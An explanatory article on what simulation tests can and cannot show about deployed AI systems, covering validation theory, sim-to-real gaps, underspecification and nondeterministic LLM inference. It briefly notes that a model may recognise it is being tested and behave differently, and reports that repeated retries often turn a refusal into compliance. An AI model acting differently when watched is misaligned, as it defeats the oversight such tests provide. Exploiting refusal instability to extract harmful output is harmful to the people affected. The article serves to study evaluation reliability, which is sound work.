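# Validation limits of testing: what simulations can and cannot show about a deployed AI system

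## What a simulation test is and what validating it means

A simulation test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an experiment that runs the system against a program imitating part of the environment where it will be deployed. For example, driving software steers through a virtual city, or a customer-service chatbot talks to a second chatbot that plays the customer. Developers run such tests before a release, regulators read the results, and researchers use them to compare systems. Most of these people infer that a system that passed in simulation will behave the same way in use.

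The test alone cannot justify the inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, some risks emerge only in new deployment contexts or through interactions that no developer controls. The methods for checking the inference are also new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took public comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. According to its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

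### What the inference connects

The *system under test* is the exact model, software and settings that ran in the test. The *deployed system* is the model, software, settings and surroundings that users or the physical world interact with. The *simulator* is a program that stands in for some part of the deployed system's surroundings or components.

Applying a simulation test's results to the deployed system requires four assumptions. The first is that the company deploys the same model, software and settings that it tested. A new set of instructions or a compressed copy of the model breaks this assumption. The second is that the simulator responds to the system's actions in much the same way as the real surroundings would. The third is that the artificial setting does not itself change the system's behaviour, which can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. The fourth is that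 the scenarios left out of the test would have gone the same way as the few that the tester ran.

In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) describe a simulator as encoding how a system behaves, including chance, and stepping that behaviour through time. Its output, the simulation trace, records how the simulated system behaved. A *sim-to-real gap* exists where traces do not match real observations. Liu and David attribute much of the gap to idealisation, because simulators often leave out details that can look minor, such as friction, air resistance, changes of light or sensor delay. Adding artificial noise helps only partly, because it rarely captures the full complexity of real operation.

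### Verdicts and fidelity

A *verdict* is the pass, fail or no-judgement result that a test gives for one stated property. The property must be precise enough to test, and "the light changed" is not, because it leaves open when to check. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared smart-home commands in a simulator called SimuHome with the same commands in a real home. Waiting three seconds before the check in SimuHome raises one agent's success rate on light changes from 44% to 62%. If a camera cannot tell "on" from "off" in the afternoon sun, Zhan and colleagues record a no-judgement verdict, because otherwise missing evidence would count as agreement.

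*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the real thing, for a stated purpose. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) states that raising fidelity narrows the gap and that a wide gap is often a symptom of low fidelity. The definition includes a purpose because no simulator matches the real thing in every respect. A simulator that ignores a lamp's colour may be adequate for testing whether the lamp turns off.

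*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from older simulation practice, which aims for enough fidelity for a declared use, not for maximum realism. The paper is about world models, learned programs that generate video of what would happen next, which some developers now use to test driving and robot software. It reports measurements of two driving world models, and the one with the better video followed driving commands less well. This matters because a test of driving software depends on how the simulated road reacts to the steering. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that judging visual quality cannot replace measuring that reaction.

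### Verification and validation

Simulation engineers distinguish between verification and validation, which ordinary English treats as synonyms. In an instruction on its models and simulations, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines *verification* as determining that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. It defines *validation* as determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a specific intended use. Validation compares the simulation with what people know about the real thing, and DoD calls that knowledge the *referent*.

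Suppose the specification of a driving simulator gives every road the grip of dry asphalt, and a programmer implements it without error. The simulator passes verification but is invalid for any question about braking in the rain. Debugging will not reveal this, because the fault is in the specification.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, reviewed decades of disagreement among ecologists about what validation means and concluded that a validated model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. It need not be true or the best model available. Somebody has to specify the purpose, criteria and context beforehand. If the context changes, the modeller has to validate the model again, though the earlier validation still holds for the original context.

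DoD's manual for military testers, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires planners to list the range of conditions over which they will validate a simulation, along with any influential conditions they will not vary, because a simulation can be valid under some conditions and not others. It also prohibits them from validating the simulation on the data they used to create, fit or train it. So "we validated our simulator" conveys very little unless the speaker also specifies the intended use, the measurements used for comparison and the conditions tested.

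### Three claims that people run together

*Repeatability* means getting the same result again from the same recorded inputs. Apparent stability is a broader claim: the system keeps passing inside the simulator when the tester varies the scenario or the random seed. Neither is a claim about fidelity, though test reports can easily read as if they were. Measurements by Zhan and colleagues separate them in two lines:

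- In the simulator, all 240 trials with smart lights passed.
- In the real room, a camera caught 42 failures.

The simulator returned the same result every time, and the behaviour looked stable. But real lights take a fraction of a second to respond, and camera footage from that interval showed a failure that a check of the settled state missed. A case that passes in simulation but fails in deployment, like this one, is a *false clearance*.

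More runs would not have helped, because a simulator with the wrong delay built in will return the same wrong result every time. According to DoD, additional samples reduce random uncertainty but not a constant error in the simulation. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging test environments, has three principles of interpretation, one of which is to separate whether a simulation is repeatable from whether it matches the real world. It gives the example of a hardware relay. A simulation cannot establish the relay's response time, however repeatable its results are.

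A simulator can also be faithful without being repeatable. Real traffic never repeats itself exactly, so a faithful traffic simulator may well include chance and give a different result on each run unless the tester fixes the random seed. Repeatability is still useful, because without it a developer who changes the software and sees a different result cannot tell whether the change caused it.

### Language models and agents

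With language models, even repeatability takes some work. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. Software then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting that engineers call the temperature, the probability of that token is

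$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of about 73% and 27% at $T = 1$, and about 88% and 12% at $T = 0.5$. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. *Greedy decoding*, or temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest score. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. Greedy decoding is repeatable in theory, but small differences in floating-point arithmetic can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

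The choice between sampling and greedy decoding affects what a verdict means. A single pass under sampling shows only one of the replies the system might give, while a pass under greedy decoding describes a setting the deployed system may not use. Testers cannot always choose the setting. Zhan and colleagues fixed the temperature at zero for every agent they ran, and could not measure one OpenAI model because the provider accepted only the default temperature.

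An *agent* here is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a web search or a command to delete a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. These actions read and change *external state*, meaning files, databases, services and devices outside the conversation. A test of an agent therefore has to simulate, or safely contain, everything the agent can touch. Errors also accumulate, because if a simulated tool returns something the real one never would, that reply becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next action.

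### A bounded experiment on a proxy

Singh and colleagues use the word *sandbox* for any controlled environment in which testers can isolate a system, watch it, intervene and keep the evidence. A sandbox test, in their account, is a bounded experiment on a proxy of the deployed system. They would have testers write up every result in the same form. In this sandbox, under these assumptions, with these interventions and this way of measuring, the system satisfied property $P$ over the scenarios that actually ran, with a stated uncertainty. The result then supports a deployment claim $D$ only as far as the assumptions justify. $P$ is what the tester measured and $D$ is what everyone wants to know, and six filters stand between them:

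- Fidelity: which physical and digital channels the sandbox represents, such as contact forces, sensor calibration or communication delay.
- Coverage: which events, and which positions of an attacker, the executed scenarios included.
- Observability: which hidden states the monitors could not recover.
- Containment: what limits the harm that the system can do while the test runs.
- Transfer: what justifies extending the observations to the target setting.
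- Governance: who may review the evidence, and how it enters a decision.

Writing the assumptions down lets us trace a later failure to a specific one. For example, if a robot's gripper presses too hard and the force sensor misses the spike, the observability assumption was wrong, whether or not the other five held.

Two of their worked cases show the filters in use. In the first, driving software has a high success rate in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Singh and colleagues grade the tester's control over the scenarios as strong and the realism of the sensors and scenery as moderate. The evidence on hardware timing and on transfer to real roads is weak if nobody has measured either. Under their rule, a claim can be no stronger than the weakest support it needs, so the claim that the software drives safely in cities is then weak. A narrower claim, that the software handled these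 modelled scenarios in these recorded runs, can still be strong.

The other case is an agent that does well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. Complete logs can provide strong evidence of its successes there. But there is no evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts, so the claim that the agent is safe to use on them is unsupported. Another thousand tasks of the same kind would not change the grade for either the successes or the safety claim.

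These grades are qualitative judgements about specified set-ups, and the paper reports no new success rates. The rule limits what a reader may infer but does not estimate how likely a failure is. It helps in choosing what to measure next, which for the driving software is device timing or a field comparison rather than more simulated drives.

### Why developers simulate all the same

Testers use simulation partly because, as Liu and David note, simulated data is cheaper and faster to produce than real data. They also note that simulators allow controlled experiments on complex scenarios. For example, a tester can replay the same near-collision and change only the rain, which isn't possible on a real street.

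Safety is also part of the reason for using simulations. Zhan and colleagues chose lights for their measurements because a false clearance cannot be tested safely on a real burner. DoD lists similar limits on live military testing: threats and targets that are unavailable, forces that cannot be assembled, and scenarios too large or dangerous to create.

The cases that most need a simulator often have the fewest real measurements to validate it against. DoD tells planners to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where no live data exist for part of a simulation's range, planners can use sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model or expert review, and they may be able to validate the simulation's components separately. Even then, the lack of live data can prevent officials from accrediting the simulation for that part of its range.

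## Why a match with observations does not prove a simulator right

Developers usually validate a simulator by comparing its output with measurements of the real system. A match is evidence for the simulator, but it does not prove that the simulator works the way the real system does, or that the two will agree under other conditions. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain why in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They were writing about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, the kind scientists were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. They expected the same principles to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

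### The argument, step by step

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its dictionary sense, to prove true. They accept that an algorithm may pass verification in the narrower sense engineers use, but deny that anyone can prove a whole model of a natural system true.

The argument begins with the claim that a statement or model can be proved right only in a closed system, where nothing it leaves out can affect the outcome. A writer who intends to stay home and revise a paper if it rains may still go out in the rain because of a death in the family. The stated intention was honest but incomplete. Arithmetic is closed because people have fixed what its symbols mean. A groundwater model is open because modellers have to use incomplete measurements, average over blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, and make assumptions to interpret their instrument readings.

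In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes later distinguished three ways in which a model is open: what it includes, how well its equations describe the process, and how well its numbers describe the particular case. A simulated customer for testing a chatbot is open in all three. Its developer decides whether customers ever share an account, writes a rule for how they react to a wrong answer, and picks a number for how many messages they send before giving up. An open model can still be good, but something the developer left out may change the result.

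To get a testable prediction from a model, scientists also have to make assumptions about everything else that could affect the measurement. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in one of those assumptions rather than in the model. Copernicus's theory that the earth orbits the sun implied that the stars should appear to shift over the year. When astronomers found no shift, many rejected the theory. Oreskes points out that they had wrongly assumed the stars were close enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

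A successful prediction is even harder to interpret. Different models can produce the same output, in which case the data can't be used to choose between them. Scientists call this non-uniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. Two wrong assumptions can also cancel each other out, and according to Oreskes and colleagues, modellers often can't tell when this has happened.

So the following inference is invalid:

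1. If the simulator is right, its output will match the observations.
2. Its output matches the observations.
3. Therefore the simulator is right.

Logicians call this mistake *affirming the consequent*. If a writer stays home to work on a paper whenever it rains, finding the writer at home with the paper does not prove that it is raining, because the writer may also work there on a sunny day.

What a match does provide is *confirmation*, meaning support that comes in degrees and never amounts to proof. Most models match some of the data and miss the rest, so their confirmation is partial. Probability theory shows how much a given match is worth:

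$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more likely a match is if the simulator is right than if it is wrong. If a right simulator would almost always match and a wrong one would match one time in ten, a match multiplies the odds that the simulator is right by about ten. But if the modeller kept adjusting the simulator until it matched, a wrong one would have matched too, so the match hardly changes the odds.

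Some hydrologists tried to guard against this by tuning a model on one part of their data and testing it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues report that the model typically fitted the rest poorly and was then tuned again, so the test became part of the tuning. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Varied tests give stronger evidence than repetitions of one test, because a wrong simulator is less likely to pass them all. For this reason, Oreskes and colleagues disagree with planners at Yucca Mountain who thought it wasteful to test a model under conditions that the regulations did not cover.

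### One perfect match, two errors

A car's stopping distance shows how errors can cancel. Say the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car at 8 m/s². At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car covers $0.5v$ metres before it starts to slow and $v^2/16$ metres while braking, so the true stopping distance is

$$d = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{16}$$

The developer of a driving simulator leaves out the delay. The simulated stopping distance is then $v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the braking rate, and the developer adjusts $b$ until the result matches a track measurement of 35 m at 20 m/s. This gives a $b$ of 5.71 m/s², much lower than the real braking rate. The simulator now gives the correct distance at 20 m/s even though both its delay and its braking rate are wrong.

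| Speed | True distance | Simulated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.25 m | 8.75 m | −2.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 35 m | 35 m | 0 |
| 30 m/s | 71.25 m | 78.75 m | +7.5 m |

The error is $0.025v(v-20)$, so the simulator underestimates stopping distance at every speed below 20 m/s, and does so most at 10 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the simulated car stops with more than a metre to spare, but the real car hits the pedestrian. Repeating the comparison at 20 m/s, where the error is zero, would never reveal this problem.

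The simulator would also mislead engineers who wanted to improve the car. Halving the real delay saves 5 m at 20 m/s, but the simulator has no delay to shorten, so it would show no benefit.

Adding a delay $t$ to the simulator does not fix the problem by itself, because any values of $t$ and $b$ with $20t + 200/b = 35$ fit the measurement. The true pair fits, but so does a delay of a quarter of a second with brakes of 6.67 m/s². A second measurement at 10 m/s identifies the true pair, but only because the example has no hills, rain or worn tyres, each of which would add another unknown. Oreskes calls this the "complexity paradox": the more processes modellers include for realism, the harder it is for them to know whether their tests mean anything.

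Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, give an example from river modelling. River models include a number for the roughness of the bed, which should depend on grain size. Where a tributary joins, modellers commonly set this number much higher than the grains would suggest, because a one-dimensional model omits the turbulence there and extra roughness has a similar effect on the flow. The adjustment is reasonable, but the number no longer describes the bed, and a value tuned for one model may not suit another. Errors can also cancel in AI testing, as they did in some of OpenAI's forecasts of how its models would behave in use.

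### Trained models that agree only on the test

A person wrote the braking simulator, so another person can read it and notice that the delay is missing. This is much harder with a simulator trained on data, such as a world model.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they had it predict forces, but the formula that best described its predictions was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likens this to the difference between Kepler, who fitted curves to the planets' orbits, and Newton, who explained them. It reports that gravitational forces did not emerge inside the model even with 20 billion tokens of training data. The missing mechanism has practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of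 probe also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the same physics.

The system under test can have the same problem. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. If $I$ people out of $N$ are infected and $S$ are still susceptible, the number infected changes at the rate

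$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I\frac{S}{N} - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal only that difference. To take round numbers, a $\beta$ of 0.2 per day with ten-day infections and a $\beta$ of 1.1 with one-day infections both give growth of 0.1 per day. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 0.4%. The equations are exactly right in both cases, so the trouble here is not a missing process. The early data just cannot settle which values are correct.

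D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

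Ten identically trained copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than they did on the standard test. The difference between deployment and training cannot be the only problem, because then the copies should all get worse in the same way. Developers could not use the standard test to choose between them.

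Recent work has found that language models with similar scores can behave differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but whose predictions overlap by only 20%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a model and changing only the seed produced variation roughly twice as large as the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, which was ±3.4 percentage points. For safety tests, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts a model fails on depend much more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data. The correlation was 0.984 between models from the same run and 0.811 between runs that differed only in their seed.

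*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, is somewhat reassuring because it found that accuracy for each model size was generally consistent across seeds, with two exceptions. It also attributes the large variation in its bias scores to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences, so some apparent divergence between models may be measurement noise. But stable average accuracy doesn't rule out underspecification, in which models with the same average score behave differently. A developer who retrains a model from the same recipe and gets the same score should still test the retrained model as a new system.

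### What a proof about software covers

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that mathematically proving software correct leaves the same gap as testing. The proof shows that a program meets its specification, but both rely on a simplified model of the world, and the proof does not check whether that model is accurate.

Smith's smallest example is a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and one could prove that it always will, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out the trivial answer.

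In the larger example, on 5 October 1960, the US missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. Officials doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm, since the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

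The same limit applies to the software around an AI agent. A developer might prove that the permission code never lets the agent delete a file marked "protected", but the proof does not show that people have marked the right files.

Smith adds that simulation tests a program only against the model and never tests the model itself against the world. This is true of running a system in a simulator, however many times, but too strong for a simulator that somebody has compared with field data. That comparison does test the model against the world, though only on the things somebody thought to measure.

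### Is fitness for purpose an answer?

Many simulation engineers reject the standard of proof behind these arguments. Rykiel counts a model as validated if it is acceptable for its intended use, and he replies that the critics confuse validation with certainty. He adds that replacing "validation" with "confirmation" gains nothing, because dictionaries treat the two as synonyms. He accepts that a match with observations does not show that a model's mechanism is right, but points out that a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict well. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) recommends that modellers judge validity separately for each question and each set of conditions, against an accuracy range they set early in development.

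The braking simulator supports this reply. Its error is less than a metre between 18 and 21 m/s. If a developer needs stopping distances only in that range and can tolerate an error of a metre, the simulator is valid for that use despite its two false assumptions. The 1994 argument is no reason to stop using it. The two sides also disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since Oreskes and colleagues are willing to call a model's performance good or poor relative to particular data.

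However, the developer cannot tell from the match at 20 m/s where the valid range ends. That requires either measurements at other speeds or a good reason to trust the mechanism, and the match is not a good reason. Sargent concedes that sufficient accuracy under numerous conditions does not guarantee that a model is valid everywhere its users intend to apply it, and that high confidence is usually out of reach if nobody can collect data on the real system's behaviour.

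Oreskes and colleagues also question who sets a model's purpose. The Yucca Mountain planners wanted models adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which assumes the regulations are themselves adequate. Likewise, a simulator may be adequate for predicting a benchmark score that has little to do with what users need.

The record of "validated" models is another reason for caution. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared old groundwater forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, though five studies is a small number, and in several cases the modellers had calibrated on data from too short a period. Bokulich and Oreskes add that validated models have failed even in their intended use, for example because small errors built up or outside conditions changed unexpectedly. Rykiel says to validate again when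 the context changes, and Sargent recommends scheduled reviews for models in long-term use. Both are sensible, but somebody still has to notice changes that happen between reviews.

Fitness for purpose therefore answers the charge that validation is impossible, but it does not justify extrapolation, and many claims about deployed AI systems are extrapolations. Suppose a company compares its simulated customers with 2,000 live refund chats, and its chatbot resolves the same share of requests in both, to within two percentage points. The company can reasonably use the simulator to estimate that share for this version of the chatbot and for similar customers. Several other claims would still lack support:

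- Individual chats go the same way in the simulator as in use. The simulated customers might be too patient and also too vague, with the two errors cancelling in the average.
- The simulator will be as accurate for the next version of the chatbot. If the new version asks more questions, real customers may give up while the overly patient simulated ones carry on.
- The chatbot passed because it understands the refund policy. It may rely on a pattern that happens to be common in both sets of chats.
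- The chatbot will not leak one customer's data to another. If no leak occurred in the live chats, the company has no real leak against which to check the simulator, and the agreement on refunds is no evidence that the simulator reproduces the conditions that would cause one.

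## Why the same model and prompt can give different outputs

Comparing a chatbot's simulated conversations with its live ones assumes that the chatbot is the same in both. This assumption can fail because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, even when the company deploys the exact model and settings it tested. Sampling is one cause, but replies can also vary under greedy decoding. Computers round as they add, so the result can depend on the order of the numbers, and a busy server does not always add them in the same order.

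### How rounding can change a word

Language models store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and four copies of 0.004.

- If it starts from 1.00 and adds the small numbers one at a time, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds back to 1.00. The total is 1.00.
- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016. Then 1.00 + 0.016 = 1.016, which it rounds to 1.02.

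Adding the small numbers first is more accurate here, but both orders follow the rules of the format. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ does not always equal $a+(b+c)$.

Suppose this total is the logit of the token "yes", and the token "no" has a logit of 1.01. Under greedy decoding, the software picks "no" if the total came to 1.00 and "yes" if it came to 1.02. The model then generates the rest of the reply based on that choice.

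Developers commonly run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. With so few digits, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16 the total is about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, both orders give the same answer. Processors often carry extra digits while they add and round only at the end, which makes such differences less common but does not remove them.

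A rounding difference changes the reply only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give the token probabilities at one point where two runs of the same question split. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. By the formula that turns logits into probabilities, the gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of $\ln(49.75/43.91)$, or about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a logit of that size is enough to turn this lead into a tie.

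### Why a server adds in different orders

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues against the usual explanation for the changing order, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many cores and the order depends on which core finishes first. According to the paper, this is not the main cause. If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit. Some GPU operations have results that depend on which core finishes first, but the computation that takes a language model from its text to its logits typically uses none of them.

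The main cause is other people's requests. To use its GPUs efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called *kernels*, choose how to divide up the work according to the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, on a GPU with two processors:

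- With one request in the batch, a processor would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum. One processor adds $a+b$, the other adds $c+d$, and the kernel combines them as $(a+b)+(c+d)$.
- With four requests, there is enough work to go round. Each processor takes whole requests and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right.

In three-digit arithmetic with $a = 1.00$ and the other three numbers equal to 0.004, the split sum is 1.01 and the left-to-right sum is 1.00. The result can differ in this way for the same user request because three other requests arrived at the same time.

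*Batch invariance* means that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Standard kernels lack this property. Other requests affect the result only through the size and shape of the batch, so no text leaks from one user's request into another's reply. Thinking Machines Lab says the problem affects servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's AI chips as well as those that run on GPUs.

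A server can be deterministic and still be unpredictable to its users. An operator who replayed all the traffic exactly, with the same requests in the same batches, would get the same replies. But a user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the rest, and the same is true of a developer testing a model on a shared server. Setting the temperature to zero, as Zhan and colleagues did in their smart-home tests, therefore does not by itself make a test repeatable. Driving simulators can also vary between runs of the same scenario, for different reasons.

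Some computations do not repeat exactly even when the batch stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one exam question through the model Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with no other requests in the batch. Four runs under one serving method gave two different token sequences. At the 280th token, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, which reversed the order of the top two candidates. The cause was the default routine for *attention*, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, and switching to another routine made the runs identical. An operator therefore has to check repeatability on the hardware and software in use.

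### How far the replies drift apart

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth, were the same in every reply. At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the versions must have diverged later. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

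Once two replies to the same prompt differ, they tend to keep differing. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 real chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. In most cases the two replies matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost no matching stretch before the next one.

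Long replies are more likely to differ between runs because they contain more near-ties. Suppose each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, independently of the others. The chance of a reply of $n$ tokens staying the same would be $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Real flips are not independent, but the calculation shows why the problem is worse for *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer.

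Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). On one test, a set of 30 American mathematics competition problems called AIME'24, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its replies to the same problem also varied in BF16, by about 9,200 tokens on average.

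The figure of 9.15 points equals two or three AIME'24 problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than two points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's replies diverged somewhere in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Many of the differences were in wording or in the route to the same answer, and others may have cancelled out in the average. So a developer can often trust an average over many questions even though individual replies are unpredictable. All four models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

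Changing the hardware explains part of the variation that Yuan and colleagues found, but load alone can change an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%.

Differences in output matter more for an agent, because its function calls can change external state. Qi and colleagues found that only two of 188 requests in a test of tool use, about 1%, produced a different function call when the shape of the batch changed. Batch shape can depend on how busy the server is, so an agent could delete a file in one test run and ask for confirmation in another because the server load differed.

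### Refusals that flip between runs

Safety tests often send a model a harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

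Those figures mix three kinds of noise. Sampling draws different tokens, rounding differences change the logits, and the judge may give different labels to the same text. Comparing runs at the same temperature partly separates them. At temperature 1.0, an average of 19.4% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the average was still 7.8%. Sampling therefore explains much of the instability at higher temperatures, but not the flips at temperature 0.

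Larsen looked for it by comparing the texts themselves. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences in the text to GPU arithmetic in batches, which is likely but which the experiment did not isolate. Where all five replies were identical, any change of label must have come from the judge:

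| Temperature 0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with five identical replies | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, requests with mixed labels | 1 | 9 |
| Share with mixed labels | 0.2% | 5.8% |

For Llama, the judge was almost perfectly consistent on identical text. About 45 of Llama's 876 requests flipped at temperature 0, and in all but one of those cases the wording of the response had changed, so numerical noise probably flips some refusals.

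The cause of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 is less clear. The judge alone caused at least nine of them, and the true number could be much higher. If the judge were as inconsistent on the other requests as on the 154 with identical replies, it would produce about 51 mixed labels by itself, well over half of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the 154 may not be typical. But a flip rate can't be treated as a property of the model without knowing how often the judge labels the same reply differently. Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

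The measured flip rate also depends on the choice of labels. Across all temperatures, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. Requests about copyrighted material were especially unstable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. This suggests flips are most common where it is unclear what the model should do.

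Even so, some of the flips matter for safety. Larsen looked at every model-request pair that produced full compliance at least once in 20 tries. In 69% of these pairs, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was five or fewer. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, so a single recorded refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

### Ways to make a server repeatable

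The simplest remedy is to keep more digits. In FP32, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 replies diverged across the 12 settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, compared with more than 90% in BF16. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Extra digits make flips rare, but they cannot guarantee identical replies because the order of addition can still vary.

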